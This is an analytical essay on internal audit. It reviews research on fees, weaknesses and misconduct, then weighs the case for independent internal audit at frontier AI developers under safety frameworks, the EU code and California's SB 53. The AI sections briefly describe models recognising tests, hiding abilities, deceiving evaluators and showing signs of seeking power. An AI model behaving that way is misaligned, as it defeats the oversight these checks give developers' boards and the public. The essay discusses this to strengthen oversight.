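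The size of the saving may also depend on how closely directors oversee internal audit, how well funded it is, and whether the company outsources it. *Audit Fee Reductions from Internal Audit-Provided Assistance* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2012) examines these three characteristics.

Internal audit may save time as well as money. Audits took significantly longer once companies had to comply with Section 404. In *The Impact of Internal Audit Function Quality and Contribution on Audit Delay*, Pizzini, Lin and Ziegenfuss (2014) studied whether internal audit affects the number of days an audit takes. According to the Journal of Accountancy's summary, their work shows how internal audit can reduce the delay. One plausible reason is that good internal auditors help management keep controls in order, so there is less to repair and retest after the year end. Another is that they can do some of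 the external auditor's work.

A lower fee or a faster audit does not show that audit quality was maintained. If the external auditor accepts internal audit's tests of 25 payments without looking at any of them, the company saves money and gets its opinion sooner. In a study of fees or delay, this looks the same as careful reliance.

### Weaknesses prevented and weaknesses found

Better internal audit should reduce material weaknesses, because internal auditors can find faults early enough for managers to fix them before year-end. It should also help companies discover more of the weaknesses that remain, which they must then disclose. Better internal audit could therefore raise or lower the number of disclosures.

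Suppose that ten of 100 companies with ordinary internal audit have a material weakness and testers find half of these, so five companies disclose one. Among another 100 companies with excellent internal audit, only six have a weakness, but testers find 90% of them, so on average 5.4 disclose one. Excellent internal audit has cut the number of companies with an undetected weakness from five to fewer than one, but a researcher who can see only the disclosures would conclude that it makes no difference or is slightly harmful.

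Lin, Pizzini, Vargus and Bardhan made the best-known attempt to separate the two effects in a 2011 study of 214 companies. Companies were less likely to disclose weaknesses if their internal auditors were better educated, used quality checks in their fieldwork, audited financial reporting, and followed up on whether managers had fixed earlier faults. These activities seem preventive, since following up on a repair removes a weakness before the year-end assessment. But disclosures were more common where internal auditors coordinated closely with the external auditor, which suggests that together they found weaknesses that either might have missed alone. One internal audit department could do all of these things, so its overall effect on disclosures would depend on whether prevention or detection was stronger.

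In his doctoral dissertation, *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) matched companies that had answered the IIA's benchmarking survey with similar companies that had not. Those in the survey reported material weaknesses in 8.4% of years, compared with 5.2% for the others, a statistically significant difference. Companies that care enough about internal audit to benchmark it may also look harder for weaknesses. It is equally plausible that companies with troubled controls are keener to compare their audit departments with others.

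These counts sometimes include weaknesses in internal audit itself. When Ege searched a database of audit opinions in November 2012, he found 85 in which the external auditor blamed a material weakness on an ineffective internal audit function. Because of such cases, good internal audit would be associated with fewer material weaknesses even if it prevented no others.

Internal auditors may also rate some faults too gently. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) reports an experiment in which internal auditors were less likely to call a problem with "tone at the top", the example that senior executives set, a material weakness than a fault in a single process. One would expect the reverse, because a bad example from the chief executive can undermine every control in the company. The disclosures may therefore omit the faults that internal auditors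 find hardest to attribute to their superiors.

### Misconduct by executives

Early research on whether internal audit deters fraud was discouraging. In the first study Ege reviews, Uecker and colleagues found in 1981 no sign that having internal auditors deterred managers from fraud. In 1990 Schneider and Wilner gave 264 participants cases in which they could misstate a company's results. Internal audit deterred them only when the amounts were material, the misstatement involved overstated assets and unambiguously broke accounting rules, and the manager had relatively little to gain. The last condition is worrying because executives who commit large frauds usually have a lot to gain.

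In 2000, Beasley and colleagues published evidence from real companies, based on 66 cases of SEC enforcement over accounting from 1987 to 1997. The companies involved were less likely to have an internal audit function than companies without a fraud. This finding concerns whether a company has internal audit, so it is of little help to a board deciding whether to improve an existing department.

Ege compared good departments with poor ones. He had 1,398 yearly survey answers from 617 companies between 2000 and 2009, and gave each a score from zero to six, with one point for each of the following:

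- more internal audit experience per auditor than the median company;
- a higher share of staff with a professional certificate;
- more hours of training;
- not using internal audit as a training post for managers;
- functional reporting to the audit committee;
- spending more on internal audit, relative to sales, than the industry average.

He counted misconduct where the SEC or the Justice Department had brought a case alleging fraud, another intentional breach or foreign bribery, or where the company had settled a class action by shareholders. This happened in 138 of the 1,398 company-years, about a third of them in computers, software and electronics. The raw averages in the two groups were as follows:

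| | Years with misconduct | Years without |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, out of six | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Average internal audit experience | 5.1 years | 6.5 years |
| Staff with a professional certificate | 49% | 63% |
| Training per auditor | 54 hours | 52 hours |

Ege then allowed for company size, industry and debt, the make-up of the board, and the expertise of the audit committee and external auditor. A company scoring one standard deviation (about 1.3 points) above average was still 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct in a given year, compared with an overall rate of 9.9%.

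He also gives a much smaller figure, a fall of 0.5 percentage points from a rate of 1.6%. This figure is for a company that is average in every other respect, which has an unusually low risk of misconduct because misconduct is concentrated at companies with several risk factors at once. The proportional reductions are similar, 24% on one calculation and 30% on the other. Ege (2015) published the main result in *The Accounting Review*.

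When Ege split quality into competence and objectivity, competence was linked to less misconduct and objectivity was not. Of the six components tested separately, only professional certificates had a significant link. Ege cautions that this doesn't show objectivity is unimportant, and his measure of it was weak. It rested mainly on whether the department reported functionally to the audit committee, as Wells Fargo's did, and on how much the company spent on the department. From 2004 onwards, more than nine in ten of the companies reported to the committee, so reporting lines varied little.

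The reporting line may also have mixed effects. Ege cites an experiment by Norman and colleagues in which internal auditors who reported directly to the audit committee played down the risk of fraud because they feared that directors would overreact and managers would retaliate. Similarly, Hoos and colleagues found that auditors were gentler in front of the committee than in front of management.

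Ismael and Kamel got a similar result when they studied earnings management in British companies. Earnings management is managers' use of the flexibility in accounting rules to make profits look better, and internal audit's competence restrained it more than its independence did. Researchers usually detect earnings management from abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that look unusual for a company of that kind, and their results are less consistent than Ege's. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a Malaysian study, initially found that better internal audit was associated with more abnormal accruals, which the researchers had not expected.

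In a 2009 paper that Ege reviews, Prawitt, Smith and Wood found that companies that narrowly missed analysts' profit forecasts had better internal audit than companies that narrowly met them. One would expect this if good internal auditors make it harder to adjust profits to meet a forecast. But companies that narrowly met forecasts had no worse internal audit than companies in general. Ege thinks enforcement cases are a better test, because abnormal accruals have little or no correlation with known misconduct.

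The link between competence and misconduct could also run the other way. A chief executive who intends to mislead investors has a reason to keep internal audit small and inexperienced, and better auditors might not have stopped him. Ege tried to address this by looking at what companies did after their misconduct came out. During the misconduct years their internal audit was worse than at matched companies, and afterwards they improved it by more than the matched companies did, mostly by having more experienced and more certified staff. He takes this to mean that the people in charge believed internal audit deters misconduct.

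This seems to be weak evidence for deterrence, because a board will spend money on most apparent remedies just after a scandal. Regulators may also insist on stronger internal audit. Ege gives the example of the drug company Amgen, which promised a new internal audit programme in an agreement with a government inspector after marketing two drugs illegally.

The finding is more useful as a warning sign, because weak internal audit can signal misconduct whether it is a cause or a result of it. Ege found that his quality score helped to identify accounting misconduct beyond what outsiders can already detect by applying a formula to a company's published accounts. The formula combines figures such as growth in unpaid customer bills and changes in profitability. A director who learns that the internal auditors are mostly new and uncertified should therefore ask why, even if she doubts that better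 auditors would stop a dishonest chief executive. Investors could ask the same question if companies disclosed anything about their internal auditors, but at present they don't.

### Reliance and the quality of the external audit

The best evidence that using internal audit's work can damage the external audit comes from the PCAOB's inspectors. *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (PCAOB, 2012) covers 309 audits by eight large firms. In 46 of these (15%), the firm signed its opinion on the company's internal control without enough evidence. In 39 of the 46, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. Another 16% of the audits had less serious faults in the work on controls. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls* puts the share of unsupported control opinions at 22% in the following year's inspections,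 although some of those inspection reports were not yet final.

The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) gives examples of audit firms misusing work done by others, most often internal audit. Some firms had used internal auditors' tests in areas that were both risky and dependent on judgement, such as parts of revenue and the value of hard-to-price securities. Others had not examined how internal audit designed its tests or whether it tested the right controls.

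In one audit, the external auditors relied on internal audit's tests of the controls over revenue but repeated none of them. The files did not show what internal audit had tested, when, or how much. Investors watch revenue closely, yet nobody outside the company had checked whether the controls over it worked. The audit presumably cost less than a proper one, so in a study of fees it would count as a success despite the missing work.

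The inspection figures do not show how often reliance on internal audit goes wrong. The 46 unsupported opinions had several causes, including weak tests of managers' reviews and of the computer reports behind them. The PCAOB's alert doesn't give the number that involved internal audit, or how often firms relied on internal audit without any trouble. Even if reliance featured in 40 of the 46 failed audits, that would not suggest it made failure more likely if it also featured in nine out of ten of the others. The PCAOB also picks many audits for inspection because they look risky, so its failure rates are probably higher than those for all audits.

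Ege's data offer a little evidence to the contrary. Internal auditors at the companies he studied spent an average of 3% of their time working directly for the external auditor, with a median of 1%. In a department of ten people, 3% is between three and four months of one person's time. After the usual adjustments, he found no significant link between this share and misconduct. But he measured direct assistance, while the PCAOB's example concerned tests that internal audit had already done. The risk seems to come more from accepting finished work than from having internal auditors work under the external auditor.

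The alert suggests that audit committees ask their external auditors about inspection findings on internal control and their causes. A committee could also ask how many of internal audit's tests the external auditor repeated and whether any results differed.

### Which findings hold up

Companies aren't randomly assigned good internal audit departments. A company whose directors are honest and careful will probably hire good internal auditors, choose decent executives and buy a thorough external audit, so these will appear together in the data whether or not one causes another. Statistical controls help with differences that researchers can measure, such as the number of independent directors, but not with those they can't, such as whether those directors read their board papers.

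The usual remedy is to find something that affects the quality of internal audit but has no other connection with the outcome, much as a coin toss decides who receives the drug in a medical trial. Ege first tried the average quality of internal audit at other companies in the same industry. This predicted the quality of a company's own internal audit, but when he used it to test the link with misconduct, the link was no longer statistically significant. He also tried a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, which requires an internal audit function. A listing did not predict quality, probably because companies that volunteer for a benchmarking survey already take internal audit seriously. Ege acknowledges that both candidates were poor, so neither result refutes the link. But because nobody has yet isolated a causal effect, the link should not carry much weight in an argument for new rules.

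The survey data are also limited because companies chose whether to answer, and 322 of the 617 did so only once in ten years. The IIA did not supply company names for the first four years, so Ege had to identify some respondents by matching the sales, assets and staff numbers they gave with public records. Audit chiefs described their own departments and may have flattered them. This is less of a concern for the number of certified staff, which is easy to count, than for opinions about how much the department contributes. The result that depends most on certificates is therefore less likely than most to be distorted by flattering answers.

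The best-supported finding is that external auditors charge less when they rely on internal audit's work. The explanation is simple, and careful companies tend to buy more of every kind of checking, which would hide a saving rather than create one. It is much less clear how much companies save, or how much of the saving comes from less careful audits. The link between competent internal auditors and less misconduct also held when Ege looked at different periods and allowed for material weaknesses, but it is only suggestive evidence of deterrence. A low number of disclosed weaknesses is, on its own, almost no evidence of internal audit's quality.

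Ege's data end in 2009, before the IIA's current Standards and before software could examine every payment in a year. Newer surveys would help, but they would still compare companies that chose their own internal auditors. A rule change at the New York Stock Exchange may soon allow a better comparison. If the SEC lets newly listed companies wait five years before setting up internal audit, researchers could compare companies that listed shortly before the change with those that listed shortly after it. Some of the later group would set up internal audit anyway, which would make the comparison less clear, but the date of the rule would not depend on how honest their executives were.

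## The case for internal audit at frontier AI developers, and the objections

Research on internal audit has concentrated on ordinary companies, mostly on their accounts. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) need internal audit too. He revised the argument in 2024 as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He means internal audit in the profession's sense, not the checks that developers run on their own models.

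### The argument step by step

Schuett first argues that the risks are hard to assess. An insurer can estimate how often houses burn down by counting past fires, but there is no such record for AI models helping people to make biological weapons. Developers therefore rely on forecasts and on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. New abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, and testers sometimes discover them long after release. Models might also learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it. Schuett thinks these methods are much less sophisticated than those used in nuclear power or aviation, so some will be flawed.

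The people who judge whether the safeguards are adequate also have reasons to conclude that they are. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that particular AI capabilities require. In the versions Schuett examined, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind committed to pausing if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, and those deciding whether it was necessary would often be the same people who wanted to release the model.

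If directors rely on executives for information about the risks, the executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett concludes that someone independent of the executives should test the developer's risk management practices and report to the board.

The conclusion depends on whether an auditor could recognise a bad practice. If specialists make mistakes because the risks are hard to assess, an auditor from outside the field might miss the same mistakes. Schuett answers that internal audit has a different job. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report.

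Judging a method is often easier than judging the risk. An auditor who does not know whether a model could help somebody design a virus can still discover that the testers had two days instead of the planned two weeks. She is much less likely to know whether two weeks would have been enough.

### Finding practices that do not work

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's evaluations might mislead it, and suggests what internal auditors could do about each:

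- The developer may never test for a particular ability. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for.
- A result in the laboratory may say little about how the model behaves in use. Auditors could try to predict later results from an early set, to learn how far the results generalise.
- The people who built the model may also run the tests and play down worrying results. Auditors could sit in on the discussions and challenge biased interpretations.
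- Most tests record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that deliberately hid an ability could pass. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves.

Examining how a developer chooses its tests and who interprets them is ordinary audit work, but testing a model for deception is research. Auditors who did that research would become part of the testing they are supposed to check, and under the IIA's rules they could not then give the board assurance on it. Schuett compares testing for deception to the work of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which tries to demonstrate how the company's own safety methods could fail. Such a team seems better placed to do this testing, and internal audit could check that its findings reach the people who decide on releases.

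The strongest part of Schuett's case concerns false compliance with a safety framework. Suppose a framework requires a test, before every release, of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. The team runs the test in March, trains the model further in April, releases it in May and records the requirement as met. An auditor who compares the dates will see that nobody tested the released version. She needs access to the records and some persistence, but very little knowledge of biology. He would also have auditors attend meetings and interview staff, because people under pressure to release a model may follow the framework only superficially.

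Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) separate compliance from adequacy in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. A compliance review assesses whether a company does what its framework requires, while an adequacy review assesses whether following the framework would be enough to control the risk. A developer could comply perfectly with a framework that is far too weak. Schuett wants internal audit to assess both, but it is much better placed to assess compliance.

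### Informing the board

Schuett's example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and lied to them. After protests from staff and the public, Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on a gap between what executives and directors know. He also warns that many details were not public and that it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

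His caution seems right. An auditor could have checked a specific claim, such as whether a safety review had taken place, but not whether the directors should trust Altman in general, and by these accounts they had already made up their minds about that. Evidence from an independent team might have helped them explain their decision to the staff. But an audit chief who collected it would have been investigating her own chief executive, and chief executives were the most common source of pressure on audit chiefs in the IIA's 2015 survey.

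A better argument for internal audit is that boards have to make decisions about models. Shortly after the dispute, OpenAI published a framework that involved its board in certain safety decisions and let it overrule management. Anthropic's framework required its board to approve changes to the framework. A director voting on a release needs to know whether the evidence behind it is sound. If executives report that the model passed its biology test, she would want to know that the test was run on the March version and not the one up for release.

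### Receiving whistleblowers

Schuett also imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a new model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to internal audit, which doesn't answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, she would not have to give outsiders technical details that might themselves be dangerous.

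He acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit. But it is not a great departure, since many North American audit chiefs already oversee fraud investigations. His suggestion that internal audit could also advise the engineer on how to protect herself is more awkward, because an auditor who has advised one side of a dispute can't easily give the board an impartial account of it. Somebody else should probably advise her.

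Staff may still keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues explain why employees might withhold information from outside reviewers, and most of their reasons would apply to internal auditors too. Employees may fear retaliation or believe that nothing will change. Those who own shares may also benefit from silence if a release makes the company more valuable. Private interviews and anonymous reporting could help, although anonymity is difficult when few people know about a test. But Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers.

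### What experts thought in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. They invited 92 people in April and May 2023, and 51 replied, about half of whom worked at the developers. One statement was that developers should have an internal audit team that assesses their risk management, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

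Of the 51 respondents, 86.3% agreed with the statement on internal audit, including 51.0% who agreed strongly, and 5.9% disagreed. Agreement was high throughout the survey, averaging 85.2% per statement. On a scale from −2 to 2, internal audit scored 1.29, slightly below the average of 1.39, and ranked 36th of the 50 statements. Nearly all respondents (98%) agreed with outside audits of models.

The statements were abstract, and agreeing with one did not commit anyone to paying for it. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons. Some respondents may also have been unsure what internal auditors would examine. All 51 gave an opinion on internal audit, but 13 answered "I don't know" when asked whether developers should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, a company-wide system for managing risk. Seven people did not agree with the statement on internal audit, so at least six of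 those 13 endorsed a team to assess risk management while being unsure about the framework.

The survey shows that few specialists, inside the companies or outside them, objected to the idea, but it is weak evidence that internal audit would work. The researchers also chose the experts themselves, probably favouring people they knew, and Schuett both led the survey and made the case for internal audit.

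### Friction and cost

Schuett accepts that researchers and executives may find internal auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and that audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods. The board might then have ordered OpenAI to repeat the assessment, which could have taken weeks or months more.

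Schuett replies that rushing is expensive too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But this argument only applies to failures that embarrass a company quickly. If a developer missed a model's ability to help with weapons, it might not be embarrassed for years, and most of the eventual harm would fall on other people. A developer's self-interest is therefore least reliable for the risks that worry Schuett most. He concludes that voluntary adoption is not enough and that regulation may eventually have to require internal audit.

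Internal audit could also either reduce or increase legal liability. In his first version, Schuett suggested that executives who follow good governance practice might find it easier to show that they had met their duty of care. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review can also help to prove negligence if it shows that a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond. An audit report would therefore protect executives only if they acted on it. That is a good incentive once the function exists, but the risk of liability may persuade a cautious company lawyer that it's safer not to create one.

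### Capture and skill

The revised version adds capture by senior management as a separate limit. The Wells Fargo case showed that a reporting line to the board does not guarantee that auditors will ask uncomfortable questions. Schuett recommends complementing internal audit with outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards. This is sensible, although a developer that can capture its own auditors may also have some influence over outsiders it selects and pays.

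His third limit is that internal audit works only if the auditors are able and willing to find problems. In 2023 he doubted that any candidate for chief audit executive would have all the qualities he listed, and said he had no recommendations for dealing with this. For the rest of the team, he suggested a mix of training auditors in AI and training AI governance experts in audit, advice he repeated in 2024.

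This may be the most serious of his three limits. In Ege's data on listed companies, internal auditors' competence was associated with less misconduct, but their objectivity was not. The PCAOB also tells external auditors not to use the work of people with low competence, however objective they are. A department of experienced bank auditors who had never seen a model evaluation would probably have low competence in assessing one.

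Hiring internal auditors from the developer's own safety teams would provide the necessary expertise but weaken the auditors' independence. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, warn that such people might audit controls they had recently helped to design. A waiting period would help, but it would keep auditors away from the subjects they know best.

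Outside reviewers have the same difficulty. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm, and none scored high on both knowledge of AI and experience of compliance reviews. The largest accounting firms scored high on reviews and low on AI, while specialist firms that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, scored low on reviews and high on AI. Homewood and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of firm together, and an internal audit function could likewise pair an auditor with an engineer. The shortage is therefore a weak reason to prefer outsiders, but it probably means early audits of either kind will miss a lot.

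The problems that auditors miss matter more if people assume the auditors caught everything. Schuett mentioned the danger of false reassurance in the first version of his paper, but he doubted that anyone would treat internal audit as a complete solution. He may have been too optimistic, because Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that banks had drawn false comfort from their three lines of defence.

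He also acknowledged in 2023 that the benefits were "somewhat speculative". Nobody had studied internal audit at an AI developer, and the findings from other industries didn't match the benefits he was claiming. The revised version omits this from its list of limits but still calls for empirical research once a developer has an internal audit function to study.

### The objection that outsiders should do it

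In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside auditors with deep and secure access to confidential information, and for a body modelled on the PCAOB to hold those auditors accountable. They think the public is right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Gomez and colleagues, who favour internal audit, accept that outsiders may be sceptical of a purely internal team for the same reason.

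The objection is a good one if a developer offers internal audit to the public as proof of safety. Customers and insurers have little reason to rely on a report by the developer's own employees, even if they are allowed to read it. But Schuett's argument is mainly about directors, who can question the auditors and replace their chief. He regards outside audit as a complement to internal audit and says that developers should not be able to grade their own homework.

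Internal auditors have more access and time than external ones. Schuett notes that an external audit is usually a snapshot, and that developers may not want to share details of unreleased work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose continuous monitoring. They describe four levels of assurance, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level, and say the top two are not yet feasible. Internal auditors could examine some of the evidence that outsiders can't yet reach, but the public would benefit only if the board acted on their findings.

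### Auditing without settled criteria

An auditor needs something to compare her findings with. Schuett gives the example of an external auditor, who checks a company's accounts against a recognised accounting standard. He concedes that no audit methodology for frontier AI exists yet. Writing one is difficult because the field has not agreed on good safety practice, and any methodology might soon be out of date.

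A developer's safety framework can serve as a substitute, but parts of these frameworks are too vague to test. Homewood and colleagues quote an Anthropic policy saying that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic could comply with that without consulting anyone. They also cite OpenAI's first framework, in which OpenAI called its risk thresholds "speculative". An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with commitments like these without telling the board anything useful.

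Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional wording with conditions that trigger a definite action, and asking reviewers to list the commitments that are too vague to assess. Internal audit could start compiling that list immediately. If a company's payment policy required "appropriate approval", an auditor would ask who decides what is appropriate before testing any payments. An auditor could ask the same question about a policy on releasing models, and the board could then insist on an answer.

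### Where the comparison with financial control holds and where it breaks

Internal audit would transfer most easily where a developer's controls resemble financial ones. A developer might require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would need to run it. This rule can fail in the same ways as the payment rule, and an auditor can test it with the same methods. Gomez and colleagues say that methods from IT and cybersecurity audit transfer well to controls such as access, logging and incident response.

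The directors' dependence on managers' reports is similar too. The differences are mostly in what happens after an auditor starts looking.

| | Control over financial reporting | Controls over frontier AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A framework from an outside body, usually COSO | Largely the developer's own safety framework |
| Definition of failure | A material weakness, which means the same at every company | Thresholds that each developer sets for itself |
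| Duty to report | Management publishes a conclusion every year, and larger companies need an outside opinion | Varies with the law and with what the developer has promised |
| Evidence | Thousands of similar transactions | Plenty of access records, but few release decisions |

A developer that is about to breach its safety framework may be able to change it, whereas a company with weak financial controls can't rewrite COSO's framework to make its controls pass. If the developer changed its framework, an auditor who tested only compliance would find nothing wrong. Internal audit should therefore also examine changes to the framework, including who proposed them and whether a model was close to a threshold at the time.

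Financial auditors can also express the size of a problem in money. If an error of $10 million would matter to investors, auditors can assess whether a faulty control could let one through. No similar unit exists for a model that gives a novice slightly better advice on a dangerous laboratory procedure, so two competent people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the safeguards had failed.

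An auditor can learn much less from sampling release decisions than from sampling payments. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or about three releases a year. If a developer's release process went badly wrong one time in five, independently each time, there would still be about a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three releases in a year were sound. An auditor can study each decision in detail, but she would learn very little about how reliable the process is from a year without failures.

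The legal duty to report gives financial findings much of their force. A finance chief who rejects internal audit's view of a material weakness must still sign management's conclusion, and at a larger company the external auditor may publicly disagree with it. Gomez and colleagues describe a weaker arrangement in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and must report the results to their board or an equivalent body. If that body sides with the head of research, the auditors' finding may not be reported to anyone else.

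## What AI developers have in place and what laws and codes ask of them

Schuett wrote in 2024 that frontier AI developers did not seem to have internal audit functions. Late in 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was giving assurance on how a developer was run as a whole, or on whether it followed its own safety framework. The outside checks they describe are narrower. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular measures how well models can attack computer systems. These checks mostly don't cover models that only the developer's own staff use before release.

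This evidence is a year old and comes from outside the companies, so a developer might have a good internal audit department that researchers don't know about.

### Certificates and job titles

Developers publish their security certificates, usually on a web page called a trust centre. Gomez and colleagues mention SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. In a SOC 2 report, an outside accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security, for example whether people who leave the company lose their access. An ISO certificate shows that a company meets a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. The ISO standard on information security, ISO/IEC 27001, requires certified companies to carry out internal audits of their security management at planned intervals.

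A developer with that certificate must therefore carry out what the standard calls internal audits. But the standard has the results go to the relevant managers, and the audits need only cover information security. ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard on managing AI systems, works the same way. A developer certified under it could truthfully tell customers that it audits its AI management internally, even if its directors never saw an audit report.

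The title is also ambiguous at a company with a proper internal audit department, because a department that tests only supplier payments and one that also tests release decisions may both have a chief audit executive who reports to the board. Job notices help a little, since one that asks for an accounting qualification and Sarbanes-Oxley experience is probably for financial work. A department that covers safety would also need people who can read evaluation logs, and a charter that mentions the safety framework. But a company that is about to list its shares will probably hire accountants first, whatever it plans to do later.

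### Five developers and their boards

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, which builds its own models, have been listed for well over a decade. Their audit committees oversee internal audit functions, and an outside firm gives an opinion on their financial controls every year. xAI belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, and SpaceX went public in June 2026.

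A developer inside a large group can call on experienced auditors but has to compete for their time. Alphabet's audit chief has to weigh a model release against risks in advertising, cloud computing and phones, and at SpaceX the competing risks include those from rockets. The existence of an audit department doesn't show that its staff have ever looked at a model evaluation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual boards, which would affect whom an audit chief reported to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of the directors, four of the seven according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly control a single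 share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Co-founder Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, and co-founder Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director.

Directors chosen by people who do not profit from the share price have less reason to resent an audit that delays a release. But Anthropic's trust only chooses and removes directors, who then rely on papers from executives, as other directors do. An executive also chairs Anthropic's full board, so an audit chief who reported to it would need an audit committee without executives, and private meetings with that committee, even more than audit chiefs elsewhere do.

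In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the trust has final authority. He thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks more like a general governance body than an AI safety body. If he is right, an audit chief who relied on the trust's directors for protection might lose that protection in a dispute with the founders, whom she would also be auditing.

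He also notes that Anthropic has committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, but has not committed to slowing development on its own. Embedded evaluators might get some of the access that internal auditors have. They would not replace internal audit unless the board could also direct their work and hear from them privately.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model, stayed with the non-profit foundation that controls the company. A financial internal audit team would normally report to the company's own audit committee. If that team found that a release had broken the safety framework, the finding would also have to reach the foundation's committee, and someone would need to write that reporting line into the charter.

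Some developers have promised outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, which is close to the work Schuett had in mind. In an earlier version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic said it would commission such a review about once a year. A yearly review is much better than none, but a developer can drop the promise when it next rewrites the policy.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking for internal audit by name. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause.

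A developer that signs the code has to assign four responsibilities. Executives own the risks, a separate executive supports and monitors them, someone else gives assurance that the whole process is adequate, and a body at board level oversees it. This is the Three Lines Model under different names. The code also bars the monitoring executive from running research or product development, so that the second line is somewhat independent of the first.

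The code gives internal audit as an example of how to provide assurance. A large signatory can meet the assurance part of the commitment by assigning it to someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". Gomez and colleagues therefore conclude that developers can decide how to structure the function and whether to outsource it.

Much depends on what counts as equivalent to internal audit. A developer might give the job to a senior member of its safety team who writes to the board once a year. She may know the subject better than any auditor, but if she helped design the evaluations and her bonus depends on the head of research, the board is effectively getting management's self-assessment. The Commission could reasonably ask who can remove her and whether she has recently worked on what she reviews.

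Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, among other duties, none of which mentions internal audit. A developer that follows the code has an accepted way to show that it meets those duties, while one that doesn't sign has to find its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. A signatory would not break the law merely by lacking an assurance function, but it would have a weaker answer if the Commission asked how it knows that its safeguards work.

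### American laws and promises

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied in full to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out and how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not mention internal audit, so a developer could describe either an internal audit function or a committee of managers as one of its governance practices.

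An internal auditor can still test whether a developer has met its legal duty to publish any materially changed framework, with its reasons for the change, within 30 days. If the auditor finds that the release team began using a looser threshold in June and the company published the change in September, that is a clear breach to report. The rule partly closes the loophole of rewriting a framework just before breaking it.

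SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who asked internal audit to check compliance before she announced it would find it easier to show that her statement was reasonable than one who asked only the team that runs the tests.

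The penalty is at most $1 million for each violation. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity would probably cost more than the fine.

The law also protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report dangers. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least every quarter. Internal auditors whose work covers safety would probably qualify for this protection. They could also run the channel, although the developer decides who does.

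California's legislators had earlier preferred outside auditors. Their bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire one every year. The auditor would have had to assess the developer's internal controls, and so would have had good reason to ask whether anyone inside the company had already tested them.

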